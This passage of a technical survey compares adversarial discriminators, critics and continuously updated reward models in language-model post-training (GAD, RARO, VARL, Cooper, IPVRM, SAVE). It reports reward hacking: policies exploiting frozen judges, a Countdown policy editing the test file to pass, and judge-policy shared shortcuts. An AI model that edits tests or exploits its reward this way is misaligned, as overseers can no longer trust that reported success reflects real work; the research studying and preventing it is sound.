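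Replay can also push the student the wrong way by reversing which answer scores higher. If the student overshoots to 90% A, a discriminator trained on its latest answers scores A 0.81 below B, which pushes the student back. Mixing in the same evenly split pool lowers the share of A to 70%, and A then scores 0.54 above B. The student would keep moving in the wrong direction until the pool reflected its newer answers. Ma and colleagues prove that replay brings the learned scores closer to the ideal if it reduces their variance by more than it adds in squared bias, but they assume this condition rather than derive it.

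In the Dirac-GAN, replay makes the dynamics worse. Without replay, the policy and judge circle at a constant distance from equilibrium when they take turns updating with a step size of 0.1. If half the judge's data comes from the previous 16 steps, that distance grows by about 1.5% per step, because the judge is partly trained on where the policy used to be. The benefits of replay in the straight-line example depended on fully refitting the judge each round. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether replay helps GAD.

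### Gains from the stored comparisons

Ma and colleagues trained two students from three random seeds each, with and without replay. Three language models graded the answers, and the table shows each grader's average score over four sets of prompts. The graders use different scales, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Student | Grader | Before distillation | SeqKD | GAD | GAD with replay |
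|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Replay improved the averages by 1.0 to 2.0 points. It also scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, grader and prompt set, although these are not independent tests because they share prompts and answers. Plain GAD did worse here than in the original paper. For the Qwen student, it scored only 0.1 points above SeqKD with one grader.

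Just before each of 748 updates, the team also recorded how often the discriminator scored GPT-5's answer above the student's latest answer. These figures come from a single run of each method.

| Discriminator accuracy | GAD | GAD with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Measurements below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

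The smoother curve fits Ma and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Each discriminator judged a different student, so a steadier student could produce the same pattern as a steadier discriminator. To compare the two final discriminators directly, the team had both score the same 1,024 answers. Their rankings of answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so replay changed which answers earned the most reward, but not drastically.

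The pool also covers only the last 16 steps, so it can't keep the discriminator trained against a flaw that disappeared from the student's outputs 100 steps ago. Any benefit would have to come from smoothing out quick changes, since a slow cycle would last longer than 16 steps. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes replay as a way to stabilize a discriminator for reasoning tasks.

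Another remedy is to update the discriminator less often. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a model that plays chords alongside a person, and likewise attributes unstable training to the changing discriminator. Its discriminator is updated only when it assigns the policy's chords a probability above roughly 63% of being real. This limits how often the reward changes but still lets the discriminator respond to an exploit.

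### A volatile judge and a student that doesn't collapse

Ye and colleagues call the discriminator's feedback stable, while Ma and colleagues set out to stabilize it. Ye and colleagues looked for exploitation in the student's answers, whereas Ma and colleagues tracked the discriminator's accuracy.

An accuracy below 0.5 means that the discriminator scored the student's newest answers above GPT-5's more than half the time. The student may have briefly exploited the discriminator by moving to text that it overrates. In GAD, that text enters the discriminator's next batch as a negative example, so the error has little time to build up. A frozen discriminator would have kept rewarding the text. The discriminator's accuracy in GAD can therefore swing widely from step to step without the student ever writing 1,300-token answers. The swings may still waste updates, which would explain why replay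 added a point or two even though plain GAD hadn't collapsed.

GAD trained for 748 updates without collapsing, but it had not reached the equilibrium at which the discriminator can only guess. The discriminator's accuracy averaged about 0.9, so it could still tell the student from GPT-5 most of the time.

Accuracy is an unreliable guide to how useful a discriminator is. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) used a similar method to train a robot arm to imitate a better-trained one. The discriminator's accuracy reached 0.998 in one early run and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 in another, but the robot's success rate remained near its initial 26% in both. The success rate reached 69% in a later run with a higher policy learning rate. That run used the same discriminator settings as another run that had failed with a lower policy learning rate, though the two also differed in other ways.

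A discriminator can separate teacher from student well and still give little indication of which student answer is best. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GAD's loss. If GPT-5's answer scores 0 and two student answers both score −1, the average loss is 0.31. If the student answers score −3 and 1 instead, their mean is the same, but the loss rises to 0.68. For any given mean, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same, but GRPO learns only from differences between those scores.

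In a rerun of GAD with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of prompts had nearly flat scores, meaning the spread among a prompt's eight answers was less than 15% of the spread across all answers at that step. This share barely changed over 1,500 steps. GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain in these groups, including noise. Generating more answers per prompt hardly helped in a test with another student.

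Cui and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the scores within each group apart, and stretched the larger differences before GRPO used them. Fewer than 2% of groups remained flat, and each of those consisted of eight identical answers. The student's score rose from 48.4 to 50.2. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, plain GAD had lengthened the average answer from 318 tokens to 396, while the modified version averaged 336, close to GPT-5's 329. The discriminator kept learning in both runs, so co-training need not lengthen answers as much as plain GAD did.

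## Adversarial critics that learn from expert answers

GAD used a discriminator to train student models to write chat answers like GPT-5's. Math is a harder test for source labels, because an answer can look like an expert's and still be wrong. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses only questions and expert answers to train models to reason. Its method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), uses no human preferences and no *verifier*, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

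The expert answers come without the reasoning behind them, which makes direct imitation difficult. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought $z$ before its answer $a$, so the probability that it gives the expert's answer to a question $q$ is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead there:

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi(z,a\mid q).$$

There are far too many terms to add up. Cai and colleagues instead start from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which gives the best policy for any judge $r_\phi$. They then ask how to change the judge so that this policy becomes more likely to give the expert's answers. The direction is

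$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(q,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(q,a)\big]\Big).$$

The judge should raise the scores of expert answers and lower those of the policy's answers, as a discriminator does. Adversarial training is therefore an indirect form of maximum likelihood if the policy reaches its optimum after every change to the judge, but in practice the policy takes only one step after each change.

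### One model in two roles

In RARO, a single Qwen2.5 model acts as both the policy and the judge, which the paper calls the critic. A training step on math problems works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, each after a chain of thought.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers. It reasons about them, then picks one or declares a tie.
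3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic judges a second set of pairs, half of them new and half from a store of all earlier ones. It earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
5. One GRPO update trains the model on both roles.

The critic's instructions ask which answer is correct, but its reward depends only on which answer came from the expert.

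### Why the critic needs pairs and ties

A simpler critic would look at one answer at a time and decide whether the expert or the policy wrote it. Suppose each question has one correct answer, which the expert always gives and the policy gives a fraction $p$ of the time. If the critic sees equally many answers from both, the chance that a correct answer came from the expert is $1/(1+p)$.

At $p=0.2$ this chance is 83%, so the critic clearly gains by attributing correct answers to the expert. At $p=0.9$ it is only 53%. At $p=1$ it is 50%, so the critic gets the same reward however it labels a correct answer and may as well guess. If it guesses, about half of the policy's correct answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and GRPO trains the policy on these meaningless differences.

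Given both answers, a capable critic can compare them and identify the correct one when the policy's answer is wrong. When the policy's answer is correct, the two match, and picking either earns the critic 0.5 on average. A tie earns it 0.55, so the critic does best to declare a tie, and the policy earns 0.6 for every correct answer. The tie option is needed alongside pairs because the critic would otherwise have to guess between matching answers.

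In this simplified case, the same critic is ideal for every policy. It outputs a tie when the two answers match and picks the correct one when they differ. Comparing answers in pairs and allowing ties makes source labels work almost like quality labels. This doesn't apply to poetry, where two poems never match and any recurring feature of the policy's writing can identify its poem.

During training, the real critic came to declare ties about 70% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved only about 41% of the test problems in DeepMath, a collection of general math questions, so many of these ties probably involved wrong answers that the critic couldn't identify.

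A judge that sees one answer at a time can still work if the reward is its estimated probability that the answer is the expert's, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In the example with $p=0.9$, an ideal judge gives every correct answer a 53% chance of being the expert's and every wrong answer 0%. It identifies the source only 55% of the time, but its scores separate right from wrong perfectly. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) reports a similar result for a policy trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The judge's accuracy approached 50%, but its scores still favored answers with smaller errors. The policy reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training with a verifier.

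That judge was a separate model, so Bou and colleagues could enlarge it without changing the policy. On a harder arithmetic task, the policy reached 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter judge, and 85.8% with a verifier's reward. They trained longer against the judges than against the verifier, so the comparison somewhat favors the judges.

### Results without a verifier

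Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. The first was Countdown, in which the model combines four given numbers to make 24. The second was DeepMath, and the third was writing poems to a prompt, with published poems as the expert answers. GPT-5 compared the policy's poems with the published ones.

| Task and policy size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
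|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

RARO came close to the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes a little arithmetic. On DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, RARO trailed the verifier by 7 to 10 points.

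RARO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on Countdown came from reasoning. With a limit of 256 tokens, RARO scored 33.1%, below the fine-tuned model's 40.7%, but with 4,096 tokens it reached 61.3%. The fine-tuned model's score did not change with the limit.

The critic can also rank the policy's answers against each other. When the 7-billion-parameter critic chose among 16 of the policy's answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. None of those answers came from the expert, so the critic was doing more than recognizing the expert's style.

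### Policies that return to old tricks

Cai and colleagues saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the critic. RARO keeps its store of old answers so that the critic can still detect these strategies. The team tested the store and other parts of the method by removing them one at a time.

| Part removed | DeepMath accuracy, 1.5B | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
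| None | 41.3% | Steady improvement |
| Replay | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung widely, then the critic declared only ties |
| The critic's chain of thought | 35.9% | The critic declared only ties |
| Pairs | 36.9% | The policy's reward became very noisy |
| Tie option | 38.6% | Not described |
| Shared model | 39.4% | Not described |

Removing replay caused the largest drop, leaving RARO no better than supervised fine-tuning. The swings began after about 300 steps. Once the critic output only ties, the policy stopped learning.

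This is stronger evidence of cycling than the text GANs or GAD provided, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the drop without replay isn't clearly larger than the drop without the critic's reasoning. The evidence for the rotation itself is also limited to the team's observation and the swings in the critic's reward. Testing later critics on the policy's old answers would have shown directly whether they had forgotten the old tricks.

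Replay works here even though it made the Dirac-GAN worse. The Dirac-GAN's judge has a single slope, so it can't lower the scores on both sides of the reference at once, but a language model can learn to recognize many tricks at once if its training data keeps including them. RARO's store also reaches back to the start of training, unlike the 16-step pool that Ma and colleagues added to GAD.

Even with replay, the rewards of the policy and the critic oscillated on poetry, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. The ideal critic still depends on the policy in this task. Cai and colleagues also set the critic's tie reward at 0.5 for poetry, the same as it would average by guessing, so it had no incentive to declare a tie when it couldn't tell the poems apart. Nobody has tested whether the critic's dependence on the policy or the tie reward caused the oscillation. Cai and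 colleagues suggest that some of it might occur because several styles are equally good.

Swinging rewards don't necessarily mean that a policy is repeating itself. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy to write abstracts for US medical research grants, with real abstracts as the reference. The judge's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered on new abstracts but stayed high on stored ones, which suggests that the policy kept finding new ways to fool the judge instead of reusing old ones. But the judge was also training on the stored abstracts, so it may have memorized some of them.

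By the end, evaluators with biomedical training mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% before training. Five language models made the same mistake in 35%, up from at most 4%. So the policy improved a great deal despite the swings.

### Multiplying the discriminator by a verifier

When a verifier is available, it can supply part of the reward while a discriminator supplies the rest. *Right in the Right Way* describes such a method, called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). *Right in the Right Way* defines the reward as

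$$R(x,y)=V(x,y)\,D(x,y),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

Using the probability $D$ itself keeps the reward between 0 and 1. GAN-style methods often use $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ instead. Here, that would give a correct answer with $D=0.2$ a reward of −1.39, less than the zero for a wrong answer, so the policy could get a higher reward by answering incorrectly.

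The VARL team took four steps to keep training stable:

- **Warm-up.** As in GAD, the discriminator first trains alone, here for 20 steps.
- **Filtering.** The discriminator trains only on policy answers that pass the verifier. Its score has no effect on the others, and including them would teach it to spot failures, which the verifier already does.
- **Replay.** Half of the policy answers in each discriminator batch come from a store of recent answers, and half from a random sample of all earlier ones.
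- **Gating.** The discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%.

In a bug-fixing task, VARL raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 50% to 65%. Training on the verifier alone achieved similar accuracy, but the policy often rewrote whole programs, while VARL's edits were about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

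A discriminator can also make up for a flawed verifier. In one version of Countdown, the policy could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the problem. Policies trained on the verifier alone did this more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while the share of problems solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%.

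This protection depends on the demonstrations. About 10% of them also contained cheating, so an ideal discriminator would penalize cheating only when the policy cheated more often than that. If the policy cheated 1% of the time, the discriminator would favor cheating, though by then cheating might be too rare for this to matter. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the discriminator would probably have encouraged it.

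For story writing, the team replaced the verifier with a frozen language model, which compared each generated story with a human-written one and passed those it judged better. Policies trained on this frozen judge alone wrote ominous stories more than half the time, compared with about 10% for human writers. VARL's stories were much closer to the human mix and won almost as many comparisons as those policies' stories did. According to GPT-5.5, VARL's stories beat human-written ones 22% of the time, up from 2%.

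The discriminator in this task read short summaries of the stories instead of the full text. When it had read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely. Because length is a single quantity, a discriminator that relies on it can only push the policy toward longer or shorter stories, much like the single slope in the Dirac-GAN. The VARL team reports that its measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

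### Adding a discriminator to a fixed music reward

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* adds the discriminator's reward to a fixed one instead of multiplying the two. The policy plays chords to a live melody without knowing which notes come next. The fixed reward comes from frozen models that score how well the chords fit the melody, and from rules against problems such as long silences. A policy trained on this reward alone tends to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained of an earlier system of this kind that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

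The discriminator receives only the chords and learns to distinguish the policy's chords from those in real songs. In the table, harmony is the share of melody notes that belong to the chord being played, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Fixed reward | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Fixed reward plus discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
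| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and the gain in diversity held across three random seeds. The discriminator updated 40 times in the first 200 policy steps and only 27 times in the next 800. The study has no run with a fully frozen discriminator, so it doesn't show whether those last 27 updates were necessary.

Bou and colleagues compared a frozen judge with a co-trained one for writing research-paper abstracts. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each generated abstract with a real one, and the policy was rewarded when the judge mistook the generated abstract for the real one. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all matched the biomedical field of the real ones. However,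 the judges were different models, and Haiku had not been trained on the real abstracts, so freezing may not have been the only cause of the difference.

### What the fixed part of the reward can prevent

| Method | Fixed part of the reward | Part that keeps learning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Only the values of a win, a tie and a loss | Critic | The critic decides the result |
| Bou and colleagues | Format check | Judge | Product |
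| VARL | Verifier, or a frozen language model for stories | Discriminator | Product |
| Music accompaniment | Frozen models of harmony, plus rules | Discriminator | Sum |

The policy in RARO learns only from the critic, so it has no other signal if the critic fails, as happened when the critic output only ties. In VARL, a failing discriminator can distort the policy's style, but it can't give the policy an incentive to answer wrongly as long as the verifier is sound.

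Adding the verifier and discriminator rewards gives weaker protection against cheating than multiplying them. Suppose a policy's cheating answers always pass the verifier, but the discriminator gives them a probability of 0.01. Honest answers get 0.5 but pass only 20% of the time. Adding the rewards gives cheating an average of 1.01 and honesty 0.70, while multiplying them gives cheating 0.01 and honesty 0.10. The VARL team found that the choice made little difference for bug fixing but a large difference in the version of Countdown that allowed cheating.

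The music study shows a similar weakness. When the researchers removed the rules, the policy produced invalid chord sequences that exploited the remaining rewards, even though the discriminator was still part of the reward. Restoring only the rule against invalid sequences fixed this. When they instead doubled the discriminator's weight, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity did not increase.

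## Reward models updated during training from checked answers

The adversarial critics learn from source labels, so it is hard to separate the effects of frequent updates from those of training the judge against the policy. Math problems make this easier because a program can compare each new answer with a known solution. A judge can then learn from fresh quality labels as often as a GAN's discriminator learns from source labels. Kimi K2's critic also learns from checked answers, but Moonshot's report doesn't compare it with a frozen judge. Two smaller projects did compare updated judges with frozen ones.

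### How Cooper makes its training pairs

A learned judge is useful even when a program can check answers, because such programs reject many correct ones. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker called Math-Verify on 1,098 answers, half of them correct. It accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct (96% precision), but it rejected the other 204 correct answers (63% recall). It often failed to extract answers written in an unusual format.

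Cooper's judge, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the problem, the known solution and the policy's response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. Before policy training, it learned from 58,700 responses that Math-Verify and a second language model had labeled the same way. On a benchmark for answer checkers, VerifyRM was right 89.4% of the time and Math-Verify 79.9%. Each training step then works as follows:

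1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and VerifyRM scores them.
2. The policy takes a GRPO step on these scores.
3. Math-Verify checks the responses. One of those it accepts, chosen at random, becomes the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the new version, the assistant tries again.
5. VerifyRM takes a training step on the pair, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

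Responses that Math-Verify rejects would be easier to produce as negative examples, but 204 of the 738 answers it rejected in the test were correct. Using those as negatives would train VerifyRM to repeat Math-Verify's mistakes. A rewritten response also probably keeps much of the original's style, so VerifyRM has to use the answer to tell the two apart.

The drawback is that the policy's own wrong answers never enter VerifyRM's training data. If the policy finds a phrase that raises its score, and the phrase appears in both a correct response and its rewritten version, training on that pair does not teach VerifyRM to favor it. But if the policy stops writing correct answers altogether, Math-Verify accepts nothing and VerifyRM stops learning. Cooper therefore probably has to correct an exploit while the policy still writes some correct answers.

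### The frozen judge and the plain checker

Hong and colleagues trained two policies on 10,000 DeepMath problems with three different rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the averages cover five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.7 | 29.2 | 24.8 |
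| Math-Verify | 57.6 | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.1 | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper prints Qwen averages of 54.9 for the first row and 38.9 for the second, but these don't match its individual benchmark scores.

With VerifyRM frozen, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 reached about 58% and then collapsed around step 120. Its reward jumped to nearly 1 at the same time, so VerifyRM was accepting almost every answer. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

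This is strong evidence that the developer needed either to update the frozen reward model or to stop training early. At its peak accuracy on MATH500, the policy trained against the frozen model was about as accurate as Cooper's final policy. A developer who checked the answers during training and stopped before step 120 would have lost little accuracy on that benchmark.

Cooper's advantage over Math-Verify alone is much less certain. It was 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama, and rounding VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1 reduced the Qwen gain to 0.38. The evaluation averaged eight answers per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of continuous updating from that of the additional checked data that came with it. A reward model trained on the same pairs in advance and then frozen might also have lasted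 longer.

VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy stayed around 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, varying by less than half a point. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that updating the reward model during training didn't make it unstable. The steady accuracy does show that VerifyRM didn't forget what it had learned. But the frozen VerifyRM also kept its benchmark accuracy, since its parameters never changed, and the policy still exploited it. Accuracy on the policy's newest output would be a better test of whether the updates prevented exploitation.

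*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and updated reward models on another task. The policy writes critiques comparing two responses, and a reward model called MetaRM predicts how well each critique matches one written by a person. MetaRM became less accurate as the policy's critiques changed if it was frozen, but stayed accurate if it was updated at every step, and the policy then performed better. The updates needed no new human writing because any number of new critiques can be graded against the same human critique, just as any number of answers can be checked against one known solution.

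### A judge for unfinished answers

VerifyRM gives one score to a whole response, which doesn't identify the step where a long solution went wrong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained a judge that scores every *prefix*, meaning the response up to a given token. They call it the implicit prefix-value reward model, or IPVRM. It is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its score for the first $t$ tokens of a response is

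$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

A prefix of an answer scores high if IPVRM gives its tokens more probability than a reference model does. $\beta$ only sets the scale of the score. A verifier marks the finished answer right or wrong, and every prefix of that answer gets the same label. Training raises the scores of prefixes that led to correct answers and lowers the others. The score then indicates how likely the policy is to finish correctly from that prefix.

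The ideal score therefore depends on the policy, even though the labels are about quality. Suppose the policy correctly completes a half-written solution 30% of the time at one point in training and 80% of the time later. With balanced calibration and no margin, the ideal score for the same text rises from −0.85 to 1.39. The ideal score doesn't fall just because the policy writes the text more often, as a discriminator's would.

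The policy's reward is the sum of the verifier's result for the finished answer and a term based on changes in IPVRM's score over the course of the answer. In the full method, IPVRM also scores likely tokens that the policy didn't choose, so its mistakes can affect text that no verifier has checked.

### How unbalanced labels ruined the judge

Gao, Chen and colleagues compared five ways of handling IPVRM during the training of a Llama 3.2 1B policy.

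| Updates to IPVRM | IPVRM's accuracy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | Not described | Baseline for comparison |
| Unbalanced | Fell quickly toward chance | Worse than with the frozen judge |
| Balanced by weighting | Stable | Improved |
| Balanced by shifting the boundary | Stable | Improved |
| Balanced both ways | Stable | Best |

Before policy training, IPVRM had learned from one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. Once the updates began, the mix of labels depended on how often the policy answered correctly. The Llama policy was correct only about 8% of the time, so more than nine in ten labels were "wrong". A reward model can fit most of these labels by lowering all its scores, which doesn't help it distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

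Both repairs use $\mu$, the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are correct. *Dynamic loss weighting* multiplies the loss by $1-\mu$ for correct answers and by $\mu$ for wrong ones, so answers with the rarer outcome get more weight. The *adaptive difficulty boundary* adds $\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$ to the score before the loss is calculated. This term accounts for the problem's difficulty, so IPVRM only has to learn how each answer differs from the others.

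For example, suppose one of ten answers to a problem is correct and IPVRM currently gives them all a score of 0. Leaving out a margin that the actual loss includes, the total upward and downward pressure on the scores is:

| Update | Upward, from one correct answer | Downward, from nine wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Weighting | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shifted boundary | 0.90 | 0.90 |
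| Both | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Without either repair, the wrong answers have nine times as much influence as the correct one. Either repair alone balances the two sides exactly. Using both overcorrects in this example, but that version trained the best policy. The researchers attribute this to the judge learning most from rare outcomes, such as a correct answer to a hard problem. Weighting also removes problems that the policy always gets wrong, because it gives every answer to them a weight of zero.

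A second experiment used a Qwen3 0.6B policy. Accuracy is the average over five math benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6% |
| GRPO with the verifier only | 14.5% |
| Earlier implicit judge, unbalanced updates | 14.7% |
| IPVRM, unbalanced updates | 15.4% |
| IPVRM, balanced updates | 16.7% |

Unbalanced updates did less damage here, and the policy still did better than it did with the verifier alone. That fits the explanation, since about 23% of this policy's answers were correct during training and the labels were less lopsided. The experiment didn't include a frozen IPVRM, so it's unclear whether unbalanced updates were better than no updates.

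The Llama result is the clearest case so far of a badly trained judge making the policy worse. DeepMind's affirmative nudge prevented policy collapse by changing the policy update, whereas these repairs changed only the judge's loss. The balanced judges changed just as often, so the changing reward was not in itself the problem. A judge trained once on the same lopsided labels could also have failed.

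### Judges that label their own training data

Chat and summarization have no equivalent of Math-Verify. Two methods from 2026 keep updating the judge on these tasks without new labels from people or programs.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M. Its reward model receives each response along with the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes while processing the text. At each step, the responses it scores highest and lowest for a prompt become the winner and loser of a new training pair. A second loss term encourages one response to stand out from the rest. Training updates only a small added module and the output layer.

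R2M raised a Llama 3 8B policy's length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, it raised a smaller policy's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one chat policy and to 78.6% with another.

These gains are surprising because each new label agrees with the judge's existing ranking. The Bradley–Terry loss then widens the gap between the two scores, which reinforces the error if the ranking was wrong. The hidden states may have added useful information. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the chat win rate fell to 25.4%, lower than with an ordinary frozen judge.

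The team also updated a judge's output layer on the judge's own labels, without using hidden states. This raised the chat win rate to 31.0% but lowered the summarization win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. The judge's own labels may not explain that drop, since additional offline training on existing preference data lowered the win rate almost as much, to 67.3%.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different labeling rule in its method, SAVE. The judge has a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score clearly above this prediction count as good, and those clearly below count as bad. SAVE ignores the rest, and skips the prompt if the remaining responses are all good or all bad. The table compares the rules by the judge's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

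| How the judge labels the responses | With a Qwen2.5 3B policy | With a Qwen3 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Highest score against lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Relative to the group's actual average | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| Relative to the predicted average (SAVE) | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The highest-against-lowest rule always labels one response as better, even when both are equally good. SAVE found that the judge then learned superficial differences between them. Using the group's actual average as the threshold has a similar weakness, because some responses will fall below it even if all of them are good. With a predicted average, every response in a good group can score above the threshold, and SAVE then leaves that group out.

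The team also trained fresh policies against the finished judge. With Qwen3 4B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with the original judge, 53.3% when the judge and policy trained together, and 54.2% for the fresh policy. The order was the same for the smaller policy. These results suggest that much of SAVE's benefit came from what the judge had learned, and that the judge didn't have to keep changing for a new policy to benefit. GAD doesn't include this test.

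### When the judge and policy share a shortcut

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge and policy that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on shared shortcuts. For example, suppose the judge slightly overrates a confident tone. The policy learns to sound more confident, the judge labels the most confident responses as winners, and training the judge on those labels strengthens its bias. New responses don't correct the error, because the judge labels them too. The reward rises and the judge fits its training labels well, so neither measure reveals the problem.

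The survey's main evidence is URPO, which trains one model as both policy and judge. According to the survey, rewards the model generated entirely by itself often failed to produce a reliable judge, so human preference data remained necessary.

The failure is easier to see in math training without known solutions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) treated the policy's most common answer to each problem as correct. Accuracy improved at first and then dropped rapidly. The labels became less accurate before the drop, and hiding the wrong ones kept training stable. In the most extreme cases, according to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), a policy ends up giving the same answer to every problem while its reward keeps rising.

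A review of such methods, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), explains why they can work at first. In one experiment, 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most of the wrong answers differed from it, so they correctly earned no reward. This no longer holds if the policy's answers converge on the same mistake.

Continuously updating the reward model doesn't remove the problem either. The review cites an experiment that used the model's confidence in its own answers as the reward. The policy exploited a frozen version of this reward after about 100 steps, but did not exploit a version that changed with the policy during the full 150 steps. In longer runs from other experiments, training on the model's own confidence also collapsed.

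The objection applies much less to Cooper, IPVRM and MetaRM, which receive outside information at every step. If Cooper's policy and judge both started to favor a useless phrase, Math-Verify could still supply pairs in which the phrase made no difference. But IPVRM's collapse shows that accurate outside labels aren't always enough, because the judge can still learn the wrong pattern from an unbalanced set of labels.

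R2M and SAVE both improved on outside benchmarks, which counts against the idea that self-labeling must end in a shared shortcut. Longer answers, a common shortcut, don't explain R2M's gains, since its AlpacaEval answers were about 8% shorter than those from ordinary training. But language models graded the chat answers, and they may share other biases with the reward models. In the SAVE paper's tests, R2M's length-corrected gains were only 0.3 and 1.1 points. Both methods also started from reward models already trained on preference data, so they had outside information even without new labels.

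SAVE's failed variants suggest that this kind of updating can be fragile. With a Qwen3 4B policy, the judge gained 1.3 points of accuracy under one labeling rule and lost 7.4 under another. Occasional outside checks may be safer. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
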